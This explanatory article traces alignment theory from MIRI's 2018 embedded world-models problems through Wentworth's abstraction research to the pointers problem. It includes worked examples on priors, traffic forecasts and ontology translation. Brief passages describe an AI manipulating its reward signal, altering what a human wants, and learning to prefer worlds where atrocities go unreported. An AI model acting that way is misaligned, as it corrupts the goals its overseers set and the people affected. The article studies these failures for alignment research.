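# Natural abstractions research and the embedded world-models problem, 2018 to 2026

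## What were the embedded world-models problems of 2018?

Natural abstractions research belongs to the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Its main question is whether different minds in the same world end up dividing it into the same concepts, such as trees, gears and people. John Wentworth started the work in 2019 in response to "Embedded Agency", a list of problems published in late 2018 by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. "Embedded Agency" concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of its four clusters of problems, embedded world-models, concerns how such an agent can model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it.

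### Cartesian and embedded agents

Most theories of rational action separate an agent from its environment and connect the two through fixed channels that carry actions out and observations in. Such an agent is usually called a *Cartesian agent*, after Descartes, who separated mind from matter. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call it "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain, which is outside the game.

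The standard mathematical case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, meaning no computer could run it, so none of the computable worlds it considers can contain AIXI.

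An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any program running on a real computer. Demski and Garrabrant's example, Emmy, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as the things around her. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave another reason to distrust the picture of an agent with input and output channels on the podcast AXRP (2021): human values may not be expressible in terms of human inputs and outputs. For example, a parent wants her children to be safe even if she would never find out that they weren't.

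The four clusters of the list come from Emmy's four differences. Decision theory is about how an agent can compare possible actions when the action it will take is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models is about making good models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation is about how an agent can build, or grow into, a more intelligent successor that serves its original goals. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of a single agent from working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant see all four as parts of one problem and warn against treating them as separate.

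### Why the world does not fit inside the agent

Writers in this field call an agent's model its *map* and the world its *territory*. Every map has an *ontology*, the set of things and variables it uses to describe the territory. A sailor's chart of a bay shows depths and buoys, while a geologist's map of the same bay shows layers of rock. An agent can observe some of the variables in its model directly but has to infer the others, called *latent variables*, as a doctor infers an infection from a cough and a fever.

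Emmy is part of the world she models, so a complete model would have to include her, along with the part of her that stores the model. Her model of herself alone would have to be as big as she is. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. If the agent has n bits of memory and the rest of the world has m bits of detail, an exact record of an arbitrary state of the whole takes n + m bits, but the agent can store only n.

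A short description could avoid this problem, since a world with regular laws may compress very well. Demski and Garrabrant allow for that in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the blog version of this part of the list. An agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but it could work out the consequences only very approximately. That leaves a different problem, logical uncertainty (discussed below), which is hardly smaller.

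The cluster has seven items: realizability, logical uncertainty, high-level models, multi-level models, ontological crises, naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning.

### Realizability

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is among those hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". An agent can't count on realizability if it is too small to store even one fully accurate hypothesis.

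To see what then goes wrong, suppose an agent assumes a coin is either coin A, which lands heads 75% of the time, or coin B, which lands heads 25% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. The coin is actually fair. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by three and each tail divides them by three.

Suppose the first 100 flips bring 53 heads and 47 tails. Heads lead by six, so the odds are 3⁶, or 729 to 1, for coin A. The next 100 flips bring 44 heads and 56 tails, which is not unusual for a fair coin. Now tails lead by six, and the odds are 729 to 1 for coin B. The agent has gone from 99.9% confidence in one false hypothesis to 99.9% confidence in another. It will keep switching for as long as the flips continue, because the lead keeps changing with a fair coin. It also puts the probability of heads near 75% after the first 100 flips and near 25% after 200,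 when the true probability is 50%.

If the fair coin had been in the prior with the same weight as the others, the odds would have favored it over coin A by about 65,000 to 1 after the first 100 flips. More evidence helps when the prior includes the truth, but otherwise it only moves the agent between wrong answers.

Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can fail without realizability. The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth without settling. Things it calls 75% likely may not happen 75% of the time. It may get averages and other statistics wrong by any amount, guess badly at latent variables, and misidentify what causes what. The first four failures occur in the coin case, where the coin's bias is a latent variable that the agent puts at 75% or 25%. The failure with latent variables matters most for later work, since Wentworth's mathematics is largely about such variables.

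One guarantee still holds. If an agent's loss is its total surprise in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then a Bayesian's loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h in its set by at most log₂(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. With a prior of one half, the limit is one bit. After the 200 flips, the agent has lost about 238 bits and coin B about 237, which is within the limit. But the guarantee is worth little when every hypothesis in the set is poor. Here, a forecaster who said "50%" every time would have lost only 200 bits.

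AIXI's predictions have a guarantee of this kind relative to every computable predictor, even if the world isn't computable. But the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume realizability. In a passage that appears in MIRI's *September 2020 newsletter* (2020), Demski wrote more generally that a Bayesian without some special prior relies on realizability for its beliefs to converge.

### A map that changes the territory

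The world can also react to the map. In MIRI's example, someone must map the final route of a road under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate, however much memory the mapmaker has. This *self-reference problem* isn't named among the seven items, but Demski and Garrabrant give it its own section directly after realizability.

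The two are connected through games. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both played to win and could each predict the other better than chance would be in the mapmaker's position. Assuming realizability here, meaning that each player has the other's true strategy among its hypotheses, is not only unrealistic but may lead to a contradiction. Game theory's remedy is to have each player choose each move with probability one third, so that neither gains by deviating. This describes what the world is like but doesn't explain how the players would learn it.

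Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a more general solution, *reflective oracles*. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle, and it answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with access to one can treat other agents as ordinary computations of the same kind as itself. The solution requires unlimited processing power, so these agents know every consequence of their beliefs.

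### The other six items

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. For example, a chess player can know all the rules without knowing whether White can force a win. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Starting from computable guesses about mathematics and updating on each new proof doesn't solve the problem. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so none of the starting hypotheses is correct, and the probabilities swing back and forth much as they did for the coin. Logical uncertainty also makes it harder to learn from ordinary evidence, because one can't credit a hypothesis with a successful prediction without knowing what it predicted.

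Garrabrant and colleagues had offered a partial answer in 2016, called logical induction. Traditionally, a believer counts as rational if nobody can devise a set of bets on which the believer is sure to lose. Logical induction weakens this standard by counting only bets based on quickly computable facts.

*High-level models* describe the world in terms of things like tables and chairs. Someone crossing a room needs to know where the chair is and can ignore its atoms. Any agent much smaller than its world has to use such models. Demski and Garrabrant want a formal account of them, partly so that people can understand the parts of a machine's world-model.

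*Multi-level models* are several models of the same world at different levels of detail. An engineer treats a bridge as beams and loads until a crack appears, then considers the grain of the steel. The open problem is when to switch levels and how to translate between levels that don't match. A contradiction between two levels may be harmless, since the coarse model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. Standard probability theory offers little help in telling which. One reader of the illustrated version of *Embedded World-Models* commented that the models needn't form a hierarchy, because one can group the same people by family, organisation or ideology, and none of these groupings is a higher level than the others.

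An *ontological crisis* happens when an agent's goals are defined in an ontology that it has replaced with a better one. For example, a machine might have the goal of guarding a lump of gold and a physics in which gold is a basic, continuous substance. It then learns that there are only particles, and nothing in the new theory is labeled "gold". Peter de Blanc had proposed a method for such cases in 2011. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people mostly avoid this problem, because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, so a revolution in physics does not remove it. They would also like to know what happens to values when those high-level models change.

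*Naturalized induction* is the problem of learning a world-model that includes the learner. AIXI doesn't face this problem because it treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent. A robot does, because its physical hypotheses are about particles while its evidence is a stream of camera readings, and something has to connect the two. One proposal is a "bridging hypothesis", such as that a given brightness reading corresponds to the voltage in a particular chip of the modelled world. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how one imagines babies learning.

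*Anthropic reasoning* is reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist. Suppose a program knows that its owner tossed a fair coin and started a thousand copies of it if the coin landed heads, or one copy if it landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the program, when it finds itself running, should give heads a probability of one half or 1,000 in 1,001.

### What the list was for

Much of this was older than 2018. MIRI's earlier technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, had separate headings for "Realistic World-Models" and "Logical Uncertainty". By March 2018 MIRI had regrouped its work, and its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) already included the four clusters, along with a category for everything else. In it, Garrabrant forecast "modest" progress on world-models for the year,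 a 3 on a scale of 5, after scores of 5, 5 and 2 for the previous three years.

MIRI had a plan with these headings, but Demski and Garrabrant call "Embedded Agency" an "informal survey of obstacles" and say that they treat the research directions as an "intellectual puzzle", not an "instrumental strategy". In a comment under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, one of them described the series as a "refactoring of Agent Foundations" around a single mystery, with mostly the same problems. He likened this research to science and other alignment work to engineering.

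They published it on the Alignment Forum and on MIRI's blog, for other researchers and ultimately for the people who will build general AI systems. The practical worry in the closing post, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, is that current concepts of agency transfer badly to embedded agents, and developers who still rely on them while building powerful systems would be in a bad position. The post doesn't directly connect most items on the list to a particular way an AI system could fail.

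The current text is a revision from 2020. Demski felt that the old version had often hinted at ideas without really explaining them. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, the world-models part gained a fuller explanation of oracles and a longer introduction to logical uncertainty, including the obstacle from Gödel's theorem. The revision also replaced a vague remark that a map inside the world "may implement some function" with the plainer "different maps create different worlds". The illustrated version had already gained 15 slides, on self-reference and the grain of truth, on 10 November 2018. None of the recorded changes adds or removes an item.

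The solution Demski and Garrabrant want is a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian theory gives to agents outside it. It doesn't have to run on a computer. A reader of *Embedded World-Models* doubted that such a theory could exist. The reader argued that theories of ideal reasoning define the ideal as a search over all the strategies an agent could carry out, but that the agent could not carry out the search itself. On this view, any real agent is one member of the set being searched, and the ideal gives no guidance on how to be a good one.

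Another reader answered with the example of chess, where nobody can search every line of play to its end, but a program can play decently by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a simple rule. The critic replied that many shortcuts approximate the same ideal, some well and some badly, and that one can't tell from the ideal which ones are good. This seems a fair criticism of any attempt to modify AIXI until it fits inside the world. It has less force against the items on high-level and multi-level models, because they start from the question of what a small model should keep and what it can leave out.

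## How did abstraction enter as an answer to them in 2019?

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019), Wentworth proposed a way to deal with most of the 2018 list at once. He claimed that "problems of agents embedded in their environment mostly reduce to problems of abstraction" and expected that solving abstraction would probably lead to solutions to the rest. He went through all four clusters but began with embedded world-models, because an agent's small size limits everything else it does.

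### Why a small map has to be an abstraction

Wentworth uses *abstraction* to mean discarding information about a system while keeping enough to make reliable predictions about some aspects of it. Someone predicting the pressure of a gas can ignore the individual molecules and keep a few totals and averages. A chip designer treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, which is occasionally wrong when noise in the wires flips an output. Wentworth was mostly interested in inexact abstractions like these. The only existing theory he knew of for measuring them was statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles.

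Another of his examples is a street map of New York City. It leaves out the width of the streets, the potholes, the power lines and the building fronts. But someone can still find the distance from Times Square to the Met by measuring between their symbols and multiplying by the scale.

An embedded agent's map can't hold the whole territory, so it has to leave information out. Wentworth doubts, for example, that the atoms in New York's streets are regular enough to compress. But a map is only useful if it predicts something, so it must keep enough information to answer some questions. Wentworth defines abstraction as leaving out information while keeping some questions answerable. Developing a theory of embedded world-models therefore requires knowing what information a map can leave out and which questions it can still answer.

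Wentworth calls such questions "queries". He listed six problems about maps, territories and queries for a theory of abstraction to solve:

1. Given a process that makes maps, find the queries that its maps can reliably answer. For example, work out what a street map is good for by watching a cartographer make one.
2. Given the correspondence between a map and its territory, translate queries from one to the other, as with Times Square and the Met.
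3. Given a territory, find the kinds of queries that a much smaller map could answer. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves too, so a small map with the concept "tree" can answer many questions about particular trees.
4. Given a territory and a set of queries, make the map that discards as much as possible and still answers them accurately.
5. Given a map and the queries it can reliably answer, find all the territories it might represent.
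6. Given several maps that answer different queries, use them together consistently. A construction crew deciding where to dig may need both a street map and a map of the water mains.

According to Wentworth, questions like these directly address four of the seven items on the 2018 list: realizability, high-level models, multi-level models and ontological crises. He didn't match the questions to the items, though some of the pairs are easy to guess. Using several maps together is more or less the problem of multi-level models, and choosing what a small map should keep is the problem of high-level models. Translating queries would help with an ontological crisis if the agent could restate its goals as queries.

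Abstraction is less closely connected to realizability. A coarse hypothesis can be true about the queries it covers without describing anything else, so a small agent might have a true coarse hypothesis even though it could never store a true complete one. For example, "This coin lands heads half the time" is short and true, and it doesn't mention atoms. But the agent that had to choose between coins A and B also had short hypotheses, and it failed because both were wrong. None of the six questions is about how beliefs should change as evidence arrives, or what happens when every coarse hypothesis is wrong too.

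The items he didn't mention are logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning. Logical uncertainty is probably the most serious omission. Wentworth's argument starts from the map's lack of space, but an embedded agent also lacks time to calculate. A reader of one of his later posts asked whether a map would still count as an abstraction if it held the right information in encrypted form and finding the key required solving a problem that was too hard. Wentworth answered that he had in effect been assuming unlimited computing power. He expected that substituting a computationally limited version of probability theory, such as logical induction, would give a similar notion of abstraction.

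A reader of *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* raised a related difficulty. The reader recalled results on games with hidden information, in which finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game is at least as hard as solving the whole game. If that holds more widely, an agent too small to solve the full problem may also be too small to find the best simplification of it. Wentworth said he would look into it.

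### The traffic map

Wentworth considered self-reference the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. His example is Google's traffic map of New York. A troll in the department of transportation could check the map and then close roads to make it wrong. Ordinary drivers can also make it wrong by accident, because a quiet route fills up when the map recommends it to everyone. Wentworth suggested that the map-makers randomise, sending different drivers along different routes until they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no driver gains by switching routes alone.

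For example, suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city each morning, by the highway or by a back road. The highway takes 10 minutes when empty and the back road takes 20, and each route takes a minute longer for every 50 drivers on it. All the drivers take whichever route is forecast to be faster. If the highway is forecast to be faster, it takes 30 minutes and the empty back road takes 20. If the back road is forecast to be faster, it takes 40 minutes and the empty highway takes 10. The forecast is wrong in both cases because the drivers act on it.

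A forecast comes true only if it predicts equal travel times on the two routes. With 750 drivers on the highway and 250 on the back road, both routes take 25 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. If more than 750 take the highway, the back road is faster, and if fewer do, the highway is faster. The service can get close to this split by recommending the highway to each driver with probability 3/4. The number on the highway would then typically be off by about 14 drivers, which changes the travel times by about 16 seconds.

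So an accurate forecast exists, but accuracy may not be the right aim. The average trip would be shortest with 625 drivers on the highway, at about 24.4 minutes instead of 25. The highway would then take 22.5 minutes and the back road 27.5. If the service published those times, drivers would switch to the highway and make the forecast false. Someone has to decide whether the service should aim for accurate forecasts or short trips. Wentworth asked what the map's "utility function" would be in such a game, and thought the answer should come from the simpler questions about maps that don't affect their territory.

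He therefore planned to develop a theory of abstraction without self-reference first, and then work on self-referential maps. He gave two reasons. First, he expected the simpler theory to supply the rules for the harder case. Second, a theory of self-referential maps has to recognise map-making processes in the territory, and the simpler theory would describe them. The second reason is stronger, because nobody can predict drivers who consult maps without some idea of what a map is. The first is only an expectation. In the traffic example, "make accurate predictions" is a clear instruction until the predictions start to affect the traffic. After that, it doesn't settle whether the service should prefer 750 drivers or 625.

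### What the other three clusters add

Wentworth then asked what the rest of the 2018 list would require of a theory of abstraction. In decision theory, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something it won't do. For example, it might ask what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even though it can see from its own program that it won't.

For this, the agent needs a *causal model*, which records which variables influence which others. The agent can use it to predict the result of an *intervention*, a change made to a variable from outside. For example, a causal model correctly predicts both that a barometer falls before a storm and that pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Wentworth therefore wanted causal models of both map and territory, with interventions on one matching interventions on the other. The agent also needs some way to recognise its own computations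 and actions on the map. He left the question of how an agent should treat copies of itself for later, when decision theorists could build on a theory of abstraction to answer it.

An agent that recognises itself in its own world model has solved a good part of naturalized induction. That ability is one of the conditions the theory has to meet, but Wentworth gave no method for meeting it.

Self-improvement is harder still, because the agent must model the whole process that makes its maps and then change that process. Its goals are written in terms of the old map, so they may not translate to the new one, and they may never have made sense in the territory. Wentworth called this "hard mode" and deferred it until the theory could handle causal models and maps that contain themselves. He acknowledged that some self-improvement problems, such as rewriting a program to run faster, have nothing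 to do with abstraction, but his intuition was that these are usually easier.

An agent whose parts have their own goals can't model itself as a single closed unit. It needs algorithms that recognise other systems that model the world, including those inside itself, so the theory has to be computable. Wentworth explicitly ruled out oracles, which excludes reflective oracles, the most general solution to self-reference that Demski and Garrabrant had described. He thought alignment needs these recognition algorithms in any case, because a machine meant to help people must first find the people in its model of the world.

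A theory that met all these requirements would solve much of embedded agency, but partly because the requirements already include much of embedded agency.

### Demski's objection

Demski replied in the comments that studying maps without self-reference could lead to the right theory, but he expected the self-referential case to give more guidance because it rules out many tempting simplifications. He also pointed out that much of a map's usefulness comes from its effects on the territory, so one has to choose maps carefully to avoid disastrous self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead savers to withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A forecast that the bank will survive would also have come true, so one can't choose between the two forecasts by accuracy.

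Demski's main worry was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Without self-reference, statements can reasonably be treated as true or false, with some allowance for vagueness. But "this sentence is false" can't consistently be either, and some logicians have responded with logics that allow other truth values. Reflective oracles use probabilities instead, but Demski wasn't convinced that this is right. When a coin is hidden under a cup, the probability of heads describes what someone doesn't know. In the traffic example, the service could have complete information about the roads and drivers and still have to split its recommendations. Demski suspected that the word "probability" covers two fundamentally different things. He added that the same argument might apply to abstraction, so a theory built for ordinary maps could be about the wrong kind of object.

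Wentworth agreed that Demski was pointing to the right problem but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability that covers both ignorance and the deliberate randomness of games. He offered, as a reason for optimism, a puzzle in which randomness appears without self-reference. Someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and must then forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible.

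Another reader found a method that starts by listing one pair of numbers for each possible sum from 2 to 12. The pair for the true sum is the one actually rolled, and the pair for each other sum is chosen at random from those that add up to it. The reasoner then forgets everything except the list and gives each pair the probability its sum had before the roll. The list narrows the 36 possible rolls to 11 and keeps about 1.9 of the original 5.2 bits of information, none of it about the sum. Wentworth confirmed that this basically matched his own answer.

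The puzzle partly supports his view, since it shows that discarding information can call for random choices. But nobody forgets anything in the traffic game, so the puzzle doesn't show that the two kinds of randomness are the same.

They also disagreed about what an agent is. Wentworth pictured the simplest agent as a finite piece of the universe that takes in information, calculates and makes one decision. Demski pictured something more like a flow through a fluid. He argued that an agent with limited time to think can't count on getting any single decision right, so a theory can only require it to improve over time, as logical induction does. He also considered robust delegation central, while Wentworth wanted to leave it for later. Wentworth conceded that agents that learn over time matter in the long run, but he thought researchers had to understand single decisions first, just as people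 understood what cats want long before anyone had heard of evolution.

Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try, and that researchers had already studied the single-decision case much more. He didn't think Wentworth was making a mistake, though, and encouraged him to continue if he was getting somewhere.

Wentworth acknowledged that much of this was conjecture, writing that he wanted to explain an intuition rather than prove the claim. His argument that an embedded agent's map must be an abstraction is sound, largely because his definition of abstraction fits any small map that is of some use. But it doesn't follow that a theory of abstraction will explain how such an agent should learn, decide or improve itself. Wentworth only expects that it will, just as he only expects that self-reference can be dealt with later.

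Demski mentioned two precedents for Wentworth's order of work. Logical induction's inventors first secured other properties they wanted, then found that it also handled self-reference well. The philosopher Hartry Field began with vague words like "heap" and arrived at a theory of self-referential truth. But logical induction's inventors abandoned standard Bayesian reasoning, and Field abandoned classical logic. If these are a guide, Wentworth's plan could succeed and still produce something quite unlike the probability theory he started from.

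### The "Abstraction 2020" sequence

At first Wentworth still considered self-reference. In *Cartographic Processes*, published later in August 2019, he restated several of the six questions for *cartographic processes*, the chains of cause and effect that produce a map from a territory, and noted that the territory may include the map. A thermometer is a simple case, since its reading is a map of the air temperature. A thermostat works in the opposite direction, making the room's temperature match the number on the dial. It does this through a feedback loop, but someone who treats the dial as simply causing the temperature will predict the temperature well.

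Wentworth conjectured that a simple causal map can be right about a complicated territory only because the map-maker has grouped many variables into one, because something like a thermostat in the territory makes the map true, or because of some combination of the two.

In November 2019 the charitable Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $30,000 to build "a theory of abstraction for embedded agency", using real-world systems for quick feedback. Habryka (2019) wrote that one reason for the grant was that Wentworth's proposals had interested researchers at MIRI's summer fellows programme. The grant supported *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of 26 posts that Wentworth described as "research toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency".

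The sequence opens with *What is Abstraction?*, from December 2019, which connects the work to a single item on the 2018 list, multi-level models. In it Wentworth made his definition more precise. Given a detailed model of a system and a set of queries about it, the abstract model keeps exactly the information that affects the probabilities of the answers.

He noticed that if one can choose the queries after seeing the map, this makes anything an abstraction of anything. For example, a note that records only whether one paving stone in Manhattan is cracked would be a perfect map of New York for a query about that crack. He wanted to exclude such cases by looking for "natural abstractions", large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. Temperature, volume and the number of molecules, for example, answer many questions about a gas. He argued that the territory, not the person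 asking, determines which sets of queries have this property.

For the time being, Wentworth concentrated on causal models. Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), had already given a series of increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. Their work isn't about embedded agents, but when a reader pointed Wentworth to it under his post *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, he replied that he was working on essentially the same problem. In the post, he had called his project a foundation for embedded agency, and specifically for multi-level world-models.

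Intervening and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Let τ turn states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and let ω do the same for interventions. Then for every permitted intervention i, applying τ to the detailed model's states after i must give the same probabilities as the simple model after ω(i).

Suppose two pumps fill a tank, and the simple model has only their total flow, so τ adds the two rates. If someone sets the pumps to 4 and 3 litres a minute, ω turns this into "set the total to 7", and both models predict that the tank gains 7 litres a minute. The match would fail if the second pump delivered salt water and the simple model also had to predict the tank's saltiness, because settings of 4 and 3 give the same total as 3 and 4 but add less salt.

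Wentworth explained two of the stricter definitions in his review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. In a τ-abstraction, τ also determines which interventions correspond, so nobody can pick a convenient ω separately. A *constructive* abstraction also requires each high-level variable to come from a separate group of low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from technical exceptions, every τ-abstraction that allows all high-level interventions is constructive.

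Wentworth doubted this because of changes of ontology. A physicist can describe water as particles or as a fluid with a density at each point. The density at a point depends on whichever particles are there, so the group of particles that determines it keeps changing. He later withdrew the example in the comments because the step from particles to fluid turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. He concluded that the definition applied much less widely than he had thought. He proposed another counterexample, built from variables in scrambled order, and asked readers to look for flaws in it.

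The failed example matters because the 2018 list includes ontological crises, and the best definition of causal abstraction that Wentworth had found didn't cover one of the most familiar changes of ontology in physics, even without considering anyone's goals. The account also required simple models to be exact, and *Approximate Causal Abstractions* extended it to ones that are only roughly right. Geiger (2025) has since used causal abstraction as a common language for methods of finding out how neural networks work inside.

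Wentworth returned to embedded agents in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), which considers two copies of a program that each make a choice, where the outcome depends on both. He observed that calling a program an "agent" is an abstraction, since it keeps the fact that the program maximises something and ignores how. By then he considered an abstraction valid only if the ignored details of separate parts are independent once one knows the high-level facts. The two copies run the same code, so their details aren't independent, and one should treat both as a single agent.

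This agrees with existing theories in which each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. But Wentworth listed "glaring" problems with it. The outcome depends only on what the copies choose, so it's unclear why either copy should care that their inner workings match. He also hoped to keep logical uncertainty out of the theory until much later.

By June 2020 he was confident enough in some of the definitions to collect them in *Public Static*. He still introduced abstraction there as the problem of multi-level models, but he replaced the freely chosen queries with queries about things far from the system. He treated causal abstraction as an extension of that idea. None of the definitions covers a map that is part of the territory it describes.

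## Is the pointers problem a problem about embedded agents?

The definitions of abstraction that Wentworth collected in June 2020 describe how a simple model can match a detailed one. They don't cover an agent's goals, which turn a change of ontology into an ontological crisis. In November 2020 he published a post about goals and what he called the pointers problem, which he considered the main conceptual barrier to alignment. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, and an AI with a different model of the world may have nothing in it that corresponds to them. A 2011 paper had already described part of this problem.

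### Translating a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI does this by maximising the numbers in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to cause changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may manipulate it.

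He therefore looked for a systematic way to translate goals, starting with finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a "motor symbol", the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a "sensor symbol". For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

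Suppose the agent has a utility function U over the states of its old model. De Blanc uses a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the old states. The new utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities.

The hard part is choosing φ. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, and if the models are nearly identical, it should nearly match them state by state. So he also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which needn't be a true inverse, and requires that each model can simulate the other. For example, translating a state of the new model into the old model, applying an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also give matching predictions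 of what the agent will sense.

He measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation to P. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms. That must be a slip, because the matrices would then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and his explanation in words fits the version above.

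His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The translation below is its best result from ten runs. The last column adds a different goal, standing on the second square from the left, to show what happens when a state has no exact counterpart.

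| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true for the old model, where each of the two inner squares is recovered about 85% of the time. But the middle square of the new corridor is recovered only 28% of the time, because the old corridor had no middle square.

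He called the method ad hoc and said he wanted to start work on the subject, not settle it. The method works only for finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their ontologies change. The method also always looks for the best available match, even if that match is bad, and has no rule for when the agent should conclude that its goal doesn't refer to anything.

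### Where the name came from

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from earlier posts by Demski. One of them, "Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function", from 2017, is in Demski and Garrabrant's bibliography. In the 2018 list, "Stable pointers to value" is a section of the robust delegation cluster. The same cluster includes value learning, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as a successor agent's task of learning the goals of the less intelligent and inconsistent agent that made it. They ask how the successor could respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology".

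The 2018 list includes mismatched ontologies under two headings. The problem under embedded world-models is that a single agent outgrows the ontology in which its goals were written, while the problem under robust delegation is that one agent serves another whose ontology is different. Wentworth's problem is closer to the second.

Wentworth also dropped the word "stable". A human is part of the AI's world, so the AI may find it easier to change what the human says or wants than to provide what the human wants. A pointer to the human's values has to keep working despite that incentive. When a reader asked whether the pointers problem included reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with its training signal, Wentworth said he wouldn't include it. He was asking what the pointer should point to in the first place.

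### Values as a function of latent variables

*The Pointers Problem* (November 2020) opens with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. One of these worlds has a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The person would hate this but probably won't notice it in the pictures. If some pictures do show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, the AI may learn only that the person dislikes seeing mass graves in the news. It might then choose a world where killings go unreported.

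Wentworth explains the failure by modeling the human as a textbook agent. The agent has a causal model with variables X and a utility function u(X), and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)], where "do" means the agent sets the action by intervening in its model. Most of the variables are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from light and sound, and most of what they value is inferred in this way.

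Yet they care about the real values of these variables, not just their estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Wentworth later added the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, the customer doesn't get what they paid for but may never know. The agent maximises *expected* utility, and the mathematics doesn't require it ever to learn the actual utility.

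But someone might value the happiness of ghosts. Their model has a variable for it, and they want the ghosts to be happy in reality, not just in their own estimation. If there are no ghosts, this variable doesn't correspond to anything, and it isn't clear what satisfying the wish would mean. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world or in another agent's model, if any, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI an objective.

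Wentworth thought the problem was solvable in many cases. For example, he thought even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern behind the concept "tree". His later work on natural latents tries to make this idea precise.

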